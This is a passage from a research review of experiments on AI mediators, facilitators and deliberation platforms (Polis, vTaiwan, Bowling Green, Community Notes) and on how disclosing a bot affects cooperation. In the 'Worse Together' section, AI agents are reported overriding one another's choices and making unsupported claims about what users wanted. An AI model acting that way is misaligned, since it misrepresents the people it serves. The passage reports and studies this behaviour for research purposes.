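*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay et al., 2025), an earlier and larger experiment, was less encouraging. In it, 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event with a GPT-4o facilitator, a human facilitator, a single message asking people to share information, or no help. The AI got the least active members to participate more, so groups shared more information. But neither the AI nor the human facilitator significantly improved the final decision.

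Córdova and colleagues credit their success to a design that deals with three separate problems and responds to the conversation. Their facilitator also used a newer model, and their task may have been easier because the members didn't all start out favouring the same wrong candidate. A facilitator that challenges early agreement looks promising, but one success and one null result aren't enough to show that it reliably improves decisions.

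### Calming an angry dispute

People in a dispute may know what the other side wants but be too angry to offer it. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, by James Hale and Jonathan Gratch, describes a simulated dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer believes the seller sent the wrong jersey and wants a refund. The seller says the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They can negotiate over the refund, the reviews and any apologies, but if either side walks away, neither earns a bonus.

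In the experiment, 164 people played the seller. GPT-4o always played the buyer, but the sellers learned this only afterwards. Some disputes had an AI mediator based on GPT-5, some had a human mediator recruited online, and the rest had no mediator.

The AI mediator seemed to calm the sellers. A language model rated the emotions in their messages, and the average score for negative emotion fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator spoke to 0.18 just after. It didn't fall significantly after human mediators spoke, or at the points in unmediated disputes where the AI would have spoken. However, the model's ratings correlated moderately with human ratings for anger (0.58) but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03), and the negative score combined all three. For anger alone, the difference between the conditions was not quite statistically significant.

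The AI also looked for trades much more often. Everyone divided 100 points among the issues to show what mattered to them. The buyer put 57 points on getting a refund and 14 on keeping the bad review of the seller online. The average seller put 39 on avoiding a refund and 30 on getting that review removed. Here is what two possible deals on these issues would be worth:

| Deal | Buyer | Average seller | Total |
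|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund, buyer's review removed | 57 | 30 | 87 |
| No refund, buyer's review stays | 14 | 39 | 53 |

The first deal is worth more in total because the seller concedes the refund in return for something the buyer values much less. The AI suggested a trade in 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides had very different priorities, disputes with an AI mediator tended to produce more total points than those with a human one, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.056). Both kinds of mediator could see each side's priorities, which a mediator in a real dispute would first have to persuade people to reveal.

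The AI mediator did not clearly lead to more settlements. Disputes ended in impasse 47.3% of the time with the AI mediator, 54.2% with no mediator and 58.0% with a human one, but these differences were not statistically significant. With only about 55 disputes in each condition, two conditions would have had to differ by nearly 20 percentage points to reach significance, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

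It is also unclear how the results apply to disputes between two people. Only about one in five earlier disputes based on the same scenario ended in impasse, so the AI buyer may have been an unusually difficult opponent. The human mediators were novices, so their poor results are weak evidence of how professionals would perform.

### Helping people talk or proposing a deal

A facilitative mediator helps people communicate and leaves the solution to them, while an evaluative mediator also gives a view of the dispute, for example by suggesting terms. Hale and Gratch conclude that language models may naturally lean towards the evaluative style. In one message, the AI proposed a 20% store credit, which wasn't among the issues the two sides had to settle.

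An evaluative mediator can help two angry people reach a deal they would have missed. But it then influences the terms, and people may take a suggestion as a judgment about who is right. A mediator that knows each side's priorities also has a lot of power over which deals they consider.

Telling an AI facilitator not to suggest solutions removes the most obvious way it could influence the outcome, but its summaries and questions still affect which options get attention. Parisi and colleagues told their summarising facilitator to leave every proposal to the group, and the allocations still shifted.

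### Preparing people before they talk

Another approach uses AI only before the group discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had people talk privately to a chatbot for seven minutes before joining a group. The chatbot asked them to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how someone on the other side might reason. The researchers instructed it to stay neutral. For comparison, some people answered similar questions in writing on their own, and others watched an unrelated video.

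In groups of three, the 1,173 participants then discussed a US policy question, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. The researchers measured the quality of each discussion with the Discourse Quality Index, which scores messages on seven criteria, including how well people justify their views, how they treat counterarguments and whether they try to find common ground.

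Groups that had used the chatbot scored, on average, 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups (Cohen's *d*). About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if the chatbot made no difference. The chatbot groups also did better than those who had reflected in writing (*d* = 0.27), so the benefit didn't come just from having time to think. Writing alone had no detectable effect on the discussion, and it left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did.

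The chatbot helped in the 303 groups whose members had opposing views, where its effect compared with the video was 0.38. It made no detectable difference in the 88 groups without opposing views.

The chatbot also showed little sign of steering people's opinions. By the end, opinions had moved about equally far and in the same direction in all three conditions, though chatbot users tended to change their minds earlier. During the reflection stage, 30.1% of chatbot users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17.4% of those who watched the video.

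The main weakness is that the same model, Google's Gemma 4, both ran the chatbot and scored the discussions. If the model encourages the kind of argument it rates highly, the scores could rise without people noticing any improvement. Li and colleagues report that the scoring was reliable when checked against another model and against human judgments of 108 messages. Ratings of whole discussions by people who didn't know which groups had used the chatbot would be more convincing. The study also measured how well people argued, not whether they reached better decisions.

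### Rewording messages

AI can also help people with their wording while they talk. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an October 2022 experiment in which 1,574 people discussed gun regulation online, each with a partner who disagreed with them. In some pairs, one person regularly received three suggestions from GPT-3 for rewording a message before sending it. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The sender could use a suggestion, edit it or keep the original, and accepted a suggestion about two-thirds of the time.

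The partners of people who received suggestions rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did. They were also about 2.5 points more willing to respect and listen to political opponents in general. The people who received the suggestions didn't rate the conversation significantly higher. Neither group's views on guns changed more than those of people in ordinary chats. The researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

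It makes sense that the partner, who received the more considerate messages, benefited most. But some of the respect people saw in their opponent came from a language model, though the sender had chosen to express it.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites this as a model for limited intervention that improves how people communicate without changing what they believe. It also describes a 2025 test by Behrendt and colleagues, in which a tool recommended other people's comments to users of a discussion platform. Participation rose, and users didn't feel less autonomous. But *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026) cautions that not every use of AI in online discussions improves them.

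### One shared agent or one each?

Argyle and colleagues' assistant helped one person, while Parisi and colleagues' facilitators addressed the whole group. Córdova and colleagues tested both arrangements on the same task. Shared and private facilitators led to equally good decisions, but people rated the shared one higher on seven of eight questions, especially on whether it felt like a collaborator. Some people with private facilitators disliked that each member received different messages. People can also notice more easily if a shared facilitator is favouring someone, because they all see the same messages.

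Those private facilitators were all meant to help the group decide well, but a personal agent can take its user's side. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave 243 people such agents in a bargaining game. Groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Everyone played one game with each of three types of help: an advisor that recommended a move, a coach that commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate that made the move without the player's approval. Players could ignore the AI on any turn, and they couldn't see whether the other players were using it.

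People preferred to stay in control. When asked which they would use again, 44% chose the advisor and 19% chose the delegate. But only the delegate seemed to help groups. Groups without AI in an earlier study had achieved 53.7% of the maximum possible gains. Groups with access to the delegate did 8.4 percentage points better than that, compared with 2.6 points for the coach and 0.6 for the advisor. Zhu and colleagues argue that people weakened the advisor's suggestions by making them more cautious or ignoring them.

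The evidence that delegates help is thin. The gain was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033) but not after correcting for tests of three types of help (p = 0.10). The groups without AI came from an earlier study, so the researchers didn't randomly assign people to have AI or not. The gain is also oddly large. Delegate groups reached about 62% of the maximum, more than the 59.5% that AI agents reached when playing only with one another, even though people used the delegate for only about half of their offers. People and delegates may complement each other, but part of the gain could be luck.

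The advisor and coach were also at a disadvantage because players had only 60 seconds to make an offer, and waiting about ten seconds for the model to respond left them less time to consider the advice. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people must give up control to benefit from AI.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served everyone with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The study used language models and simulated users, with no human participants. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in the team could message each other.

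| Task | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget (share of the best possible value) | 64% | 30% |
| Merging software changes before a deadline (share of the best possible value) | 92% | 81% |
| Fitting urgent patients into a full clinic (share of successful bookings) | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth task, which involved group food orders and travel bookings, the single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. Separate agents often placed an order before reading a message about the request. They also overrode one another's choices and made unsupported claims about what people wanted. More of the agents did nothing when larger teams shared a computing budget.

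Simple rules fixed many of these problems. Among the Opus 5 teams that had failed to honour a request, 73% succeeded on a second attempt when the software made them read their messages before paying, compared with 46% without that rule. Clearer booking instructions raised the clinic teams' success rate to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent without those instructions. Having separate agents is therefore only part of the problem. The teams also need someone to set rules about who does what.

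A single agent has an advantage because it knows what everyone wants, but people in a dispute may not want to tell the same agent everything, and they have to trust it to weigh their interests fairly. Paliskara and colleagues mostly scored the total result for the group, so a single agent could score well while neglecting someone.

For a group with a common goal, a shared facilitator seems better, since people liked it more and it worked just as well. Choosing is harder when interests conflict. None of these experiments compared a shared mediator with rival personal advisors in the same human dispute.

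### Which kinds of help have evidence behind them?

Private preparation has the best evidence for improving a discussion between people who disagree. Its effect was modest but remained statistically significant against both comparison groups after correction for multiple tests. The best candidate for helping a group make a correct decision is a facilitator that draws out quiet members and challenges early agreement, but it needs replication because of the earlier null result. Suggested rewordings can make a conversation more respectful, at least for a while.

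The case for AI in disputes is weaker, because calmer messages and more proposals have not yet clearly led to more settlements. There is little evidence for general facilitation of a group that already agrees, except that it is popular.

None of these experiments compared an AI with a trained professional. Parisi and colleagues point out that the realistic alternative for a five-minute meeting is no facilitator, so the missing comparison may not matter there. It matters much more in a serious dispute, where people might otherwise hire a professional mediator.

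## What have deliberation platforms achieved outside the laboratory?

Deliberation platforms have drawn thousands of people into public consultations and found proposals that opposing camps both supported, some of which governments have acted on. There is much less evidence that the platforms made people less divided or led to better policies than ordinary consultations would have. Polis, the best-known platform, is good at finding what people already agree on, but this often leaves the main dispute unresolved.

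### How Polis works

Polis is an open-source website that activists, researchers and governments have used for public consultations. The organisers start by posting an open question and some short statements. Participants see one statement at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of their own, but they can't reply to anyone else's, which makes it harder to drag the conversation off topic.

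The core system uses machine learning but doesn't read the statements at all. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, a paper by its developers, explain how it works from the votes alone:

1. The software puts the votes in a table, or vote matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreeing counts as 1, disagreeing as −1 and passing as 0. The software fills each gap with the statement's average vote and leaves out anyone who voted fewer than seven times.
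2. Principal component analysis, a method that finds the main ways in which people's votes differ, places everyone on a two-dimensional map. People who vote alike end up close together.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the map into between two and five opinion groups, choosing the number that separates people most cleanly.
4. The software scores each statement by how much support it has in every group.

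To get the score, Polis calculates

(1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who vote)

for each group and multiplies the results together. Passes count as votes, so they lower the score. Here is the formula applied to two groups, first of equal and then of unequal size:

| Size of the groups | Agree in first group | Agree in second group | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 90 | 30 | 60% | 0.27 |
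| 100 and 100 | 60 | 60 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 900 and 100 | 810 | 30 | 84% | 0.27 |
| 900 and 100 | 540 | 60 | 60% | 0.36 |

In the first two rows, the same number of people agree, but the statement with even support across groups scores higher. In the last two, a statement that 84% of people support scores lower than one that 60% support, because a group's size barely affects the score. This protects a minority from being outvoted, as long as it votes distinctively enough for the clustering to identify it as a group.

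The extra 1 and 2 in the formula stop a handful of votes from producing an extreme score, but they also make a group that has not voted on a statement count as half in favour. If 90 of 100 people in the first group agree with a statement that nobody in the second group has seen, it scores 0.45, higher than any statement in the table. Anyone using the ranking should therefore check how many people in each group voted.

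### Taiwan's dispute over Uber

The ride-hailing company Uber arrived in Taiwan in 2013 and came into conflict with the taxi trade. In 2015, three ministries asked vTaiwan, a consultation process set up by civic technologists, to take on the issue, according to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023). The organisers invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and advertised on Facebook to reach the public.

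Small and colleagues report that close to 2,000 people took part and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed those that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. With the least active voters also left out, the analysis covered 98 statements and 1,238 people. (Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, gives more than 4,500 participants and 145 statements, so even the basic facts of this famous case are uncertain.)

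The participants split into one group for Uber and one against it, but both groups wanted drivers to have liability insurance, thought fair regulation was important, and saw room for improvement in ordinary taxis. The wording of a statement strongly affected whether people agreed with it. The anti-Uber group rejected the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but accepted that the taxi service could be better.

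After the software's part ended, the organisers held a two-hour public meeting to refine the results. Audrey Tang, who led the process and later became Taiwan's digital minister, took the points of agreement into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and new regulations followed.

The dispute continued past the point where accounts of the case often stop. In December 2016 the legislature raised fines on Uber drivers to the highest in the world, according to FPRI's *Uber's Taiwan Trauma* (2017). Uber then stopped operating for two months and returned in April 2017 after what it called "constructive talks" (Toh, 2017, *Uber Is Back in Taiwan After a Two-Month Suspension*). In 2019 the transport ministry proposed requiring car-rental services, a category separate from taxis, to charge by the hour or day and return their cars to the garage after each trip. An opinion article in the Taipei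 Times (2019) said that the unstated purpose was to exclude Uber, and that about 5,000 Uber drivers had gathered to protest. When the rule passed, Uber (2019) complained that the ministry had ignored 7,000 public comments.

Uber is not a neutral source, and four years is a long time in a fast-changing business. Still, the consultation found agreement on insurance and safety but did not settle how far Uber could compete with taxis, which was what the two sides were fighting about.

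People close to vTaiwan also disagree about its wider record. vTaiwan's *Where do we go as a society?* says that the process has covered more than 28 cases and that 80% led to "decisive government action", a phrase that could describe many different outcomes. In a conversation published by archive.tw (2020), Tang confirmed a count of 26 pieces of legislation but said some had been only drafts until recently. Beth Noveck, who also took part in that conversation, has taken a gloomier view. Her *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* quotes the former legislator Jason Hsu, one of vTaiwan's creators, as saying that nobody had used the platform for a major decision since 2018. Hsu said that "legislators don't take it seriously" because the government doesn't have to adopt its recommendations.

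### A 25-year plan for Bowling Green

The largest recent use of a deliberation platform in the United States was in Warren County, Kentucky, which includes the city of Bowling Green. The county expects its population to grow from about 150,000 to more than 230,000 by 2050. From 14 February to 17 March 2025, it asked people what they wanted to see there over the next 25 years. It worked with the local consultancy InnoEngine, the non-profit behind Polis, and Google's technology incubator Jigsaw.

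County News' *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning* reports that 7,890 people contributed 3,940 ideas and voted more than a million times. Fewer than 200 people usually attend Warren County's public meetings. Volunteers recruited participants at soup kitchens, flea markets and places of worship, and the organisers brought iPads to areas with less access to technology. Promotional accounts such as Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* put the turnout at one in ten Bowling Green residents, but that figure divides participants from the whole county by the population of the city alone. Turnout was about 5% of the county's population, which is still remarkable for a planning exercise.

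AI had a bigger role here than in Taiwan. Polis collected and grouped the votes. Jigsaw's Sensemaker, a tool based on Google's Gemini language model, then sorted the ideas into 12 topics and about 70 subtopics and wrote a public report. Over half of the ideas won agreement from at least 80% of the people who voted on them, according to an AI-assisted case study on Apolitical, a site for public servants. Popular ideas included bringing more medical specialists to the area and protecting historic buildings.

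A million votes spread over 3,940 ideas is about 250 votes per idea, so on average each of these percentages is based on only about 3% of the 8,000 participants. That is enough for a rough estimate of support among all participants if the voters were a fair sample of them.

After the consultation, the county went ahead with redeveloping its riverfront, asked the federal government for money, and began to explore building an amphitheatre there. But the county had already held many planning sessions on the riverfront, so the consultation mostly confirmed and refined an existing project.

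Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), which the county's leaders received in April, sets out nine priorities, including childcare, career training, land use and health. Eight groups of volunteers had reviewed the public's votes and drafted recommendations, which InnoEngine then combined. The public's influence is hard to isolate because the groups started work before the consultation and, according to Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050*, also supplied the website's opening statements. The plan's first priority is to tell a consistent story about the region, and one of the groups had been devoted to storytelling from the start. Residents may have wanted this too, but the plan might have looked similar without their votes.

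Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026) reports that staff have rearranged the votes under the headings of the county's official land-use plan, showing where people disagreed as well as where they agreed. The staff planned more public meetings and surveys for the second half of 2026 and expected to finish the new plan by the end of 2027. Someone could then compare the new plan with the votes, idea by idea, and that comparison may be the most useful result.

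For now, the claims of success come mainly from the organisers and their suppliers. Google Cloud says that the tool saved an average of 28 days of work and that 83% of residents surveyed expect it to lead to a better plan. The time saving is plausible, since sorting thousands of comments by hand is slow. The survey measured only residents' expectations, because the plan had not yet been written.

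### Why people agree so much on Polis

An earlier Polis exercise in Bowling Green had a similar outcome. According to *The Bowling Green Civic Assembly Report*, more than 2,000 people took part, and although some statements were about immigration and gay rights, most concerned matters such as traffic, on which people agreed. Organisers tend to present this agreement as a discovery that the public is less divided than it seems, but it may be partly a product of how Polis works.

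*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) provides the best evidence. It is an analysis of 119 Polis conversations by a researcher outside the project. Of the statements with at least ten votes from people other than the statement's author, 81.7% drew more agreement than disagreement. Polis also tends to show people statements that others have agreed with. For example, if two statements have ten votes each, and everyone agreed with the first and disagreed with the second, Polis estimates their support as 11/12 and 1/12, a ratio of 11. It squares these estimates when choosing what to show next, so the first statement is 121 times as likely to appear, all else being equal.

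That can't be the whole explanation, because 80.2% of statements already had more agreement than disagreement when Gelauff included those with as few as one vote. People seem to write mostly things that others will accept, perhaps because the statements they see are agreeable or because a short, sensible suggestion is easy to support. A software bug switched the weighting off from March 2025 to July 2026, so researchers might be able to separate these explanations by comparing conversations from before and during that period.

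Agreeing on Polis also requires no sacrifice. Contributors in the public goods games described earlier gave up money, but a Polis user can support better roads, more parks and lower taxes without choosing between them. Small and colleagues acknowledge that the platform is poor at ranking options. A list of popular ideas is of limited help when a council must make a choice that will disappoint somebody. Bowling Green's city commission faced such a choice in June 2026, when it voted three to two against pausing data-centre development for six months (Autry, 2026, *Bowling Green leaders consider data center regulations, reject moratorium*).

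The word "deliberation" also overstates what most participants did. In Gelauff's data, the median first visit lasted about four minutes and included 28 votes, or one every eight or nine seconds, and only 8.5% of people are known to have returned. Most participants therefore never saw the ideas that others added later.

The groups on the map also need careful interpretation. Polis always divides people into at least two groups, even if their opinions vary smoothly. It also updates the groups continually during a conversation, and each update builds on the last. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone and got a different number from the one reported in 42 of 112 conversations. Neither number is necessarily right, but a statement's score depends on who is in which group, so a different division could change which statements rank highest.

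Organisers have a lot of influence too. In the median conversation, they wrote about 18% of the statements before it opened, and across all conversations they rejected nearly half of the statements participants submitted. Participants don't find out whether the organisers accepted their statements. Many rejections are probably sensible, since duplicates waste people's time, but the published results can't show how a conversation would have gone with different statements.

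### Community Notes

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, also rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, other users rate how helpful the notes are, and X publicly shows the notes that score well enough. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) says that both systems rest on the "bridging hypothesis" that a statement represents a group if otherwise dissimilar people endorse it.

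Polis sorts people into separate groups, while Community Notes places them along a continuous scale. In its basic form, the algorithm predicts person *u*'s rating of note *n* as

*μ* + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤfₙ*,

where *μ* is the average rating and *iᵤ* is how generous this person's ratings usually are. The product *fᵤfₙ* is large when the person's viewpoint, *fᵤ*, matches the slant of the note, *fₙ*. What remains is *iₙ*, the note's helpfulness once the algorithm has accounted for people favouring their own side, and this decides whether the note appears. Nobody has to label users as left-wing or right-wing, because the algorithm estimates the viewpoints from the pattern of ratings.

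Suppose raters fall into two camps, with viewpoints of 1 and −1, and that 90% of the first camp and 30% of the second find a note helpful. If 180 raters come from the first camp and only 20 from the second, then 84% of all raters find the note helpful. The model attributes the difference between the camps to slant and estimates the note's general appeal as the midpoint, 60%. (This ignores differences in raters' generosity and the adjustments that a real system makes for small samples.) A large camp therefore can't get its favourite notes accepted just by supplying more raters.

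But a note that 60% of each camp found helpful would also score 60%. Polis would rank that note higher, because multiplying the groups' support penalises an uneven split. This simple version of Community Notes only removes the advantage of having more supporters among the raters. Calling both systems bridging algorithms hides a choice about how much lopsided support should count against a statement.

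Both systems also produce little on the hardest questions. If each camp rates the other's notes as unhelpful, no note appears, even if one is accurate. When a note does appear, it shows that people with different viewpoints found it useful, but not that its readers changed their minds or became more willing to cooperate.

### Without a control group

Polis participants choose to take part, so they may be unusually angry, interested in the issue or comfortable with technology. The scoring formula helps a little, because a camp gains no extra weight by turning up in large numbers, but it can't correct for the absence of people who stay away. Jigsaw's approach has since inspired a national project that addresses this problem by recruiting about 2,500 Americans at random from every congressional district, as PBS reported. That makes the participants more representative, though people can still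 decline the invitation.

Even when participants are recruited at random, a high level of agreement on Polis doesn't show what the platform contributed, because people vote alone and may already have agreed before they logged on. The developers hoped that showing people their common ground in real time would help break political deadlocks, but in 2021 Small and colleagues wrote that no study had yet examined how displaying the results in different ways, or not at all, affected people's behaviour. The laboratory experiments with the Habermas Machine did compare groups with and without a group statement.

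Surveying people before and after a discussion is a partial remedy. Stanford University's deliberation platform, where people talk in online rooms, had attracted more than 30,000 participants by December 2025, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026). Published reports on the platform's discussions count only people who completed both surveys, so they would leave out anyone who lost patience and left. This could make the discussions look more successful than they were.

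In a fairer test, a government would consult on several similar issues, or in several similar districts, and use the platform in a random half of them. It could then compare the two halves on how many proposals became policy and whether the losing side accepted the result. This would be slow, but a county with a 25-year plan could wait for the results.

### Can an AI summarise thousands of opinions fairly?

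Darshana Narayanan, who managed the Bowling Green project on the ground, told the Bowling Green Daily News that working through thousands of lines of text is "painful, laborious, sometimes costly" for a person. Without a tool like Sensemaker, officials might read only a few of the comments, which would also be unfair to minorities.

A fluent summary can leave people out without anyone noticing. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, warns that language models tend to amplify patterns common in their data and present associations as facts. Small groups might be at risk. In Bowling Green, for example, there were 3,940 ideas in 70 subtopics, an average of about 56 each. If a minority wrote 5% of them, a typical subtopic would contain about three of its ideas. A paragraph about the main themes could omit all three and still look like a good summary.

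There is little direct evidence on how often this happens in public consultations. The Habermas Machine gave minority opinions slightly more weight than their numbers would justify, but it had been trained on people's rankings, and participants could criticise each draft. A general-purpose model that summarises thousands of comments has neither that training nor that feedback. Using a second model to check its work isn't reliable, since the two AI judges in the Habermolt study disagreed sharply about which statements represented people best.

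One randomised trial suggests that the method of summarising matters to the public. Gelauff describes a 2024 study by Venkat, which showed a nationally representative sample either a summary from Polis or one from another algorithm. People felt better represented by summaries based on social choice theory, the study of voting rules, than by those from Polis. But feeling represented is a weak test of accuracy, because readers don't know what a summary has left out.

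Polis has one advantage over an ordinary consultation because it records who supported each idea. Anyone with the data can check a report's claim that residents want something by looking up how many voted for it and in which groups. Researchers could also identify the ideas that one group strongly supported and the rest rejected, then count how many appear in the summary. Satisfaction surveys of officials and residents can't replace that count. In Bowling Green, 96% of local leaders said the report made it easier to represent their community, according to the Apolitical case study, but they would have had to read the original ideas to know whether the report was complete.

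Revel and Pénigaud argue that officials should treat the results of such systems as a compass that suggests a direction, and never as a binding decision. That seems right for now, although it leaves officials free to ignore any result they don't already agree with.

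## Does the benefit survive when people know a machine is involved?

The benefit can survive disclosure, but not reliably. People who learn that a partner is a bot often cooperate less with it and offer it worse deals. In some settings the difference is small or absent, and in one recent experiment people who could chat with an AI they knew was an AI cooperated with it at least as much as with a person. Most of this evidence is about AI as a partner, though, and a mediator often has a different role.

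Shirado and Christakis hid their bots in most sessions, and Crandall and colleagues let S# pass as human. Whoever runs a mediator has little excuse for hiding it if it works just as well in the open, but must choose between honesty and effectiveness if it works only while people don't know about it.

### The cost of admitting to be a bot

The best-known experiment on this question separated what a partner was from what people believed it was. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had 698 people play a prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma for two players, for at least 50 rounds. About half of them played with another person. The rest played with S++, a version of S# that sends no messages. The researchers told some people the truth about their partner and told others the opposite:

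| | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Partner was human | 170 people | 180 people |
| Partner was a bot | 160 people | 188 people |

Overall, people cooperated 46% of the time with the bot, S++, and 41% of the time with humans, mostly because cooperation between humans declined while cooperation with S++ stayed steady. But people cooperated less with partners they believed to be bots, and disclosing that S++ was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated its advantage. S++ drew more cooperation than a human partner when it passed as human, but when people were told it was a bot, it drew less at first and matched human partners only after cooperation between humans had declined.

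The gap was not significant in the first round, but it appeared in the second, whether or not the partner had just cooperated, and persisted throughout the game. The bot's learning may have widened it. People defected more against declared bots, so these bots lowered their aspiration levels, as S# would, and became less likely to aim for mutual cooperation.

As a possible remedy, the researchers told another 190 people that their partner was a bot, but added that people tend to do better when they treat a bot like a person. This made essentially no difference.

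Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues describe the reaction as a prejudice. A more charitable explanation is that a program gains nothing from the points it earns, so someone who cooperates out of kindness has less reason to cooperate with it. But players probably lost points by holding back, since those who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more.

### When the label affects other people

Harrell and Traeger isolated the effect of the label more completely in two experiments on how people treat their next partner. Everyone first played ten rounds with a program that always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played tit-for-tat. The researchers told some people that this partner was a bot and others that it was a person. Everyone then played ten more rounds with a real person.

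People cooperated less with supposed bots, and were especially willing to exploit the ones that always cooperated. The label also affected the next game: in the second experiment, the odds of cooperating with a new human partner were 26% lower after playing a supposed bot than after playing a supposed person. Someone with a 60% chance of cooperating after playing a supposed person would have about a 53% chance after playing a supposed bot.

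In the first experiment this drop was larger, but people who had met a bot were also more likely to doubt that their next partner was real. In the second, the researchers mixed people from different conditions, and the extra suspicion disappeared but a smaller drop remained. Lower empathy seems to explain part of the drop. People reported less concern for a partner they expected to be a bot, and those who reported less concern also cooperated less with the next person.

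A bot's behaviour could offset the effect of its label, at least briefly. Compared with a partner who chose at random, a tit-for-tat partner nearly doubled people's odds of cooperating at the start of the next game, but this advantage had faded by about the fifth round. Everyone had a first partner, so the experiments don't show whether a well-behaved bot leaves people more or less cooperative than before.

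A label can also change who gets the money. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, studied 2,234 people in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had to divide 12 points, and any two players could make a deal without the third. Every player was human, but the screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", and players didn't know their own label. These are the averages for groups with both labels:

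| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Rounds in which the player was part of the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Earnings in those rounds | £0.996 | £0.873 |

Players labelled AI earned about 18% less, mainly because they got worse terms, not because others left them out. The gap appeared even in deals that all three players accepted, and it didn't clearly shrink over the ten rounds. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered the "human" an average of 3.3 points and the "AI" 2.4 in their opening proposals.

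Some groups read that the AI players acted independently, and others read that they acted on behalf of a human. The gap was £0.160 a round for independent AIs and £0.148 for those acting for a human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This counts against the idea that people hold back only because nobody benefits from what a machine earns. It also suggests that people who openly negotiate through personal agents, like those in Zhu and colleagues' trading game, might get worse deals just because they sent an AI.

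The group as a whole lost much less. When all three players appeared to be AI, each earned £0.768 per round, about 5% less than when all three appeared human. A researcher who measured only total earnings could therefore miss that disclosure moved money from some players to others.

### When the label makes little difference

Crandall and colleagues found that messages doubled cooperation with S#, but their participants did not know whether they were playing a machine. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) tested whether talking still helps when people do know. In two British university laboratories, 234 people played seven prisoner's dilemmas, each with an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Most played against the language model GPT-5.2 and were told so in the instructions.

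| Partner | When they could chat | Rounds in which the person cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Never | 49% |
| AI | Before the first round | 84% |
| AI | Before every round | 85% |
| Human | Before every round | About 77% |

The payoffs help explain why one conversation was enough. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 37 points instead of 30. But if this ends the cooperation, both players earn 17 points a round, and the game will last another four rounds on average. The defector gains 7 points now and can expect to lose 13 points a round later, or about 52 in total. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile for anyone who expects their partner to do the same, and a short chat can create that expectation.

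People also seemed to use different strategies with the two kinds of partner. When they could chat before every round, the most common strategy against a person was tit-for-tat, while the most common one against the AI was to cooperate whatever happened. (Cooperation broke down so rarely that the data can't separate these strategies cleanly.)

Anwar and Georgalos conclude that once people can talk, there is no machine penalty (lower cooperation with a partner because it is a machine). That fairly describes their results, but the experiment doesn't show that talking removes a penalty. No group had two people play without chatting, so we don't know whether the AI would have been at a disadvantage without chat. The AI also nearly always opened by cooperating and rarely defected first, so the experiment compared a dependable AI with ordinary people rather than identical partners with different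 labels.

The groups that chatted with the AI were in Lancaster, and the other two groups were in Birmingham. A difference between students at the two universities is unlikely to explain a jump of 35 percentage points, but it could explain a gap of 8 points.

In Mutzner and colleagues' public goods game, each group of four included a bot labelled either human or AI. The label changed average contributions by only about 0.4 tokens out of 100, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction. The test may slightly overstate the certainty of this result, because it treated the three people in each group as independent. The label also had no significant effect on how people treated a group member in a single prisoner's dilemma afterwards.

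*Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani, 2025) tested whether people follow a crowd of bots. The 1,997 participants played 11 rounds of a game in which the less popular of two options paid more. The 20 other players were all bots, which gradually moved from one option to the other. Half of the participants saw them labelled "Bots" and half saw them labelled "Players". The label changed what participants believed about the other players, but the two groups' choices differed by only about 1%.

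In both conditions, 30% of people tended to follow the majority, although it cost them money. Some of them may have been choosing at random, which could easily put a person in this category. Still, if people respond to a crowd of bots in much the same way after learning that they are bots, disclosure won't protect them from the bots' influence.

### Will people take part at all?

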